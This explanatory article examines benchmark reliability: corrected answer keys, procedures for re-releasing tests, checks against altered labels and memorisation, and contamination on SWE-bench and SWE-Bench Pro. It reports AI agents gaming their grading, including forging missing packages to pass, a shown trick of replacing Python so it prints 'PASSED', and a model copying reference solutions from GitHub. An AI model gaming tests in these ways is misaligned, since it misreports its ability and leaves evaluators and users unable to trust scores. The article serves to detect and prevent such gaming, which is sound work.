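Some benchmarks are ready to retire because models have solved them. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. That score would have been very unlikely on version 1, where 38% of the problems were faulty. Models would probably have levelled off at a little over 60%, and people might have mistaken that for a limit of the models. A perfect score is also good evidence that the corrected answer keys are right, since a model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as a faulty key. But if the AI-assisted review got a key wrong, a later model could make the same mistake and be marked correct.

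### A procedure for re-release

A maintainer with a list of confirmed faults can proceed in five steps.

1. **Freeze the old version.** Keep it available, mark it as old, and publish a fingerprint of the file so that others can recognise it. Post a warning as soon as the faults look credible. Epoch AI did this a month before its new version was ready.

2. **Log each change with a reason.** An entry should identify the item, the fault, the evidence, and what happened to existing answers. Epoch AI's repairs of January 2026 make good models:

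   | Item | Fault | What happened to existing answers |
   |---|---|---|
   | A Tier 4 problem | The grading program was faulty | Regraded for all models |
   | Another Tier 4 problem | The statement was wrong | Replaced by new runs, for models above 10% |
   | A public sample problem | The statement was wrong | Left alone, because the public set is only for illustration |

3. **Number the version, and make the number part of the benchmark's name.** It should cover the settings as well as the items. OpenAI's early FrontierMath results for its o3 model came from a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290. OpenAI may also have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, so nobody could say for certain why the scores differed.

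4. **Re-score every model, not only the leaders.** Saved answers are enough unless the question itself changed. Some older models will no longer be available, and their entries should stay on the old version's leaderboard.

5. **Publish old and new scores side by side, with a separate score for the items that didn't change.** Most re-releases lack that last figure, and it shows whether anything besides the corrections affected the result.

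To see how the extra figure helps, take a made-up test of 100 items. The maintainers leave 70 alone, correct 20 and remove ten, and then run two models again:

| | Old version | New version | Unchanged items, old run | Unchanged items, new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 42% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

Model A scores the same on the unchanged items in both runs, so its 23-point gain comes from the revision. Model B gains 28 points but also scores higher on the unchanged items, so part of its gain must come from luck or different settings in the new run. The maintainers should find out which before they publish its new score.

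## How can a reader tell whether labels were changed or memorised?

Anyone who scores a model on their own computer can edit the answer key first, and readers can't detect the change from the published percentage. Suppose a test has 500 four-option questions, and an evaluator changes the key for 15 of them to match a favoured model's wrong answers. That model's score rises by three percentage points. If a rival model gave the right answer to all 15 under the original key, its score falls by three points, and the gap between the two shifts by six points.

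Spot checks are a poor way to detect altered labels. A reader who checks 50 of the 500 items at random has about a one-in-five chance of missing all 15 altered keys, and will usually find only one or two. That looks like an ordinary error rate, close to the 3.3% average that Northcutt and colleagues found. The pattern of errors is more revealing, because even a model that got all 15 items wrong would match all 15 altered keys by chance only about once in 14 million tries. But a model that had memorised a faulty key would show the same pattern, so the reader also needs to know whether the key has changed since its release.

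None of the audits and disputes discussed so far documents anyone deliberately altering test labels to change a result. The auditors were looking for mistakes, not deliberate changes, so this doesn't show that tampering never happens.

In a related problem that researchers have documented, the system under test interferes with its own grading. The original SWE-Bench Pro software ran the hidden tests in the same environment where the agent had just worked. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without fixing anything, by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". In real runs, some agents that couldn't download a software package forged one and passed. The forgeries stopped working once the team applied each patch to a clean copy of the project and ran the tests there.

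### Five checks

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the released file | Any edit to a question or label, even one letter | Edits made before release, and changes to the scorer |
| Stated version | Honest mix-ups between releases | An edit that keeps the old version number |
| Published outputs for every item | Changed keys, faulty scorers and dropped items, because anyone can rescore | Memorised answers, and outputs picked from the best of several runs |
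| Scoring by a third party that holds the labels | A developer who edits the labels or trains on them | Wrong labels, which outsiders can't inspect |
| Independent re-run | Outputs that the model didn't really produce, and lucky runs | Memorised answers, and anything that a different set-up could explain |

A cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, works like the checksum in MLPerf's rules, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its hash. A changed hash doesn't show whether the edit was a correction, tampering or a harmless change to the line endings. A hash is also not evidence about a score unless the evaluator used that file.

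Publishing a model's output for each item lets readers check some of this themselves. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) describe a leaderboard for choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They fingerprint the prompts, publish the models' raw outputs and use a program to recheck those outputs. They also scored the same outputs against three successive answer keys, so any change in a model's score came from the labels. A reader who suspected the newest key could rescore the outputs with the older ones.

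Most coding leaderboards offer much less. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include what reviewers found and removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the findings of its SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro audits but not its verdict on each task. Companies' internal benchmarks offer even less. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement reports 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing how the company built or vetted the benchmark, so an outsider can't apply any of the five checks.

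Third-party scoring is becoming more common. For example, the software company Zapier scores models on private tasks from AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. Anthropic cites Zapier's score of 17.4% for Claude Fable 5 in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the document that reports the models' test results. Anthropic can't have edited those labels, but nobody outside Zapier can check whether they are right.

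The same document shows how hard it can be to interpret a re-run. OfficeQA Pro consists of 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 66.2%, while Databricks, which made the test, scored it at 48.1%. Anthropic gave the model extracted text and Databricks made it read the pages as images, which could explain the 18-point gap. A re-run can expose a changed label only if its set-up is close enough to the original to rule out explanations like this.

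Anthropic handled the problem better on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tool-use tasks. It checked its version of the test by replaying an older model's published runs, and disclosed that this version gives scores about three points higher than a strict copy of the original would.

### Wrong labels as a sign of memorisation

If a model has memorised the answers, checking the file and outputs or re-running the test won't reveal it, because the file is intact, the outputs are genuine and the score stays the same. Examining the model's internal activity doesn't help much yet either. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites an attempt to detect memorised text this way. For text that had appeared once or twice in training, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

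Known label errors offer another approach. A model that is right 90% of the time on a four-option test, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, will match a wrong key about 3% of the time:

$$\frac{1-0.9}{3} \approx 0.033$$

At that rate, a model would match the key on two of 60 wrongly keyed items. A model that matches 30 was probably trained on the key or on data with the same mistakes. Comparing it with similar models helps, because an error they all tend to make will raise the match rate for all of them.

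Land and Bikel made this comparison with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. To find wrong labels, they used an extended version of the Rasch model described earlier. The probability that a model with ability $\theta$ matches the key is

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models match the key with probability $c$ and the strongest with probability $d$. On a sound item, $d$ should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0, and flagged it if the second fit was better, meaning that stronger models matched the key less often. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, leaving out those with no clear answer. GPT-5.4 made that judgement from several strong models' opinions, so it isn't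 fully independent of the method.

They then looked for models that agreed with the wrong labels. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model trained to score other models' answers, stood out. On benchmarks where the label marks one answer as better than the others, it agreed with detected mislabels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It also ranks high on the leaderboard of one of these benchmarks.

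Skywork trained the model on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which may have included benchmark items. It may also have tuned the model, directly or indirectly, to do well on these benchmarks. Readers can't tell from the model's answers which explanation is right, and Skywork hasn't released the training data. Land and Bikel therefore treat the 78% as a reason to investigate, not as proof. A habit common to reward models, such as preferring long answers, seems a less likely explanation because the other reward models would probably have it too.

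Philippov and colleagues got the opposite result after professional lexicographers changed 211 labels in their test. On those items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost five. A model repeating the published key would have lost marks when the key changed, but GPT-5.5 had apparently matched the old, wrong label on only five of the 211 items.

The way the 211 items were chosen weakens this evidence. The lexicographers reviewed only labels that a panel of models had disputed, and GPT-5.5 was on the panel. If GPT-5.5 had memorised a wrong label, it would have agreed with that label, making the item less likely to reach the lexicographers. The same count for a model outside the panel would be more convincing. Philippov and colleagues call the result evidence rather than proof.

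Wrong labels also can't reveal a model that has memorised only the correct ones. To detect such a model, *Excess Separability* recommends that benchmark makers hold back a random share of the items at release. A model that does clearly better on the public items has probably seen them, because the split is random. Epoch AI's held-back FrontierMath problems serve a similar purpose, but according to the paper, MMLU and three other widely used benchmarks have no held-back items.

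#### The 31 near-impossible tasks

In coding benchmarks, a hidden test that requires a detail no one could guess is much like a wrong answer key, because it can reject a correct solution. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

One of these tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the model implemented it. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes, so the model could have learned the name without seeing SWE-bench. It still passed by using information that a newcomer to the project wouldn't have.

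The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. In the six months before OpenAI's report, the best published score rose six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Remembered details could produce a gain of that size, though this doesn't show that the rise came from tasks like these.

*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect more broadly by excluding contaminated cases from the results of leading systems. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten systems' scores fell by up to 11.8%, enough to lower a score of 80% to about 71%. On tasks estimated to need one to four hours of work, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. The largest fall on Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, was 55.9%.

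### The SWE-Bench Pro puzzle

If a model's score and the share of broken tasks add up to more than 100%, the model must have passed some of the broken tasks. On Toolathlon, Anthropic found that roughly a quarter of the tasks can't be satisfied as published, and the best score is 61.7%, so the total is below 100%. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the best pass rate is 80.3%. Only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones.

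R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3% and Fable 5 at 80.0%, while The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 80.3% as Fable 5's score. The difference hardly matters here because the two share a base model. Claude Opus 4.8, at 69.2%, and GPT-5.5, at 58.6%, could in principle have reached their scores by solving only sound tasks.

The minimum of 10 points assumes that the model passed every sound task. If it passed a share $a$ of them, $b$ is the share of broken tasks and $s$ is the score, then the contribution from broken tasks is

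$$s - a(1-b)$$

With $a$ at 90%, this comes to 17 points instead of 10. OpenAI's two reviews give these counts for the 731 tasks:

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken mainly because the tests are weak | 30 | 69 |
| Broken tasks passed, if the model passed every sound task | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks passed, if it passed 90% of sound tasks | 109 | 153 |

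**Lenient tests** explain part of this, because they make some of the broken tasks easier to pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives further evidence that tests of this kind are lenient. Project maintainers judged patches that models wrote for SWE-bench tasks, and their approval rate was about 24 points below the automated score, even after an adjustment for maintainers being stricter than usual in the study. But maintainers can reject a working patch for other reasons, such as its style. SWE-Bench Pro also has too few tasks with weak tests for leniency to explain the whole result. Even if the model passed all of them, it must also have passed at least 26 of the other 170 broken tasks (15%) by the agents' count, or 36 of 180 (20%) by the engineers'.

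**Guessable requirements** could account for that many. OpenAI calls a task "broken" if it is unfair, even if a model can still pass it. A model may guess an unstated detail from the surrounding code or happen to choose the same name as the developer. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions for 27 tasks. Every system they had tried on the original versions had failed the same 18 tasks, but at least one system had passed each of the other nine despite the faulty instructions. A single model would pass fewer than nine, but a pass rate of 15–20% seems achievable.

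Guessing is a less convincing explanation if the model passed only 90% of the sound tasks, because it would then have needed to pass nearly half of the broken tasks that don't have weak tests. A near-perfect record on sound tasks is conceivable, since the best systems pass over 99% of the tasks in Dan and colleagues' repaired version. But those systems are newer, and the original grading scripts sometimes failed correct patches, which would have kept any model below 100%.

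**Copied or memorised solutions** are the explanation with the most direct evidence, though that evidence is not about the model that scored 80.3%. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The 114 lost tasks are 15.6% of the benchmark, more than the puzzle's 10 points, although some of the losses may be due to chance. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Models differ a great deal in this respect. With open network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs.

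Blocking the network doesn't stop a model from remembering a solution. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. But the `edit_only` case shows that remembering one name can be enough. Developers know about the risk. A footnote to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 results, quoted by Ganhotra, says that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" on the benchmark. According to a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely each patch was to be memorised. If it flagged any model's patch, Anthropic removed that problem from every model's score. The check relies heavily on word-for-word overlap, so it could miss a remembered name.

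**An overstated share of broken tasks** would make the puzzle smaller. In Dan and colleagues' audit, which also flagged 200 tasks, engineers found that 45 of the flags were wrong. If OpenAI's agents were wrong equally often, about 21% of the tasks would be broken and the minimum would fall to between one and two points. Several of the researchers work at Scale AI, which made the benchmark, so they had some reason to prefer a lower figure. But the true share could just as easily be above 30%, because the engineers' count was higher and neither count covers the tasks that passed OpenAI's first filter.

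Weak tests and good guesses can therefore account for the 10 points, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that the model cheated or memorised anything. They probably can't account for 17 points, and copying is a plausible source of the rest because other models have been found doing it. The question could largely be settled if OpenAI published its verdict on each task and Anthropic published which tasks its model passed with the network blocked. Anyone could then count the broken tasks that the model passed and check whether its patches for them contain details it had no fair way of knowing.
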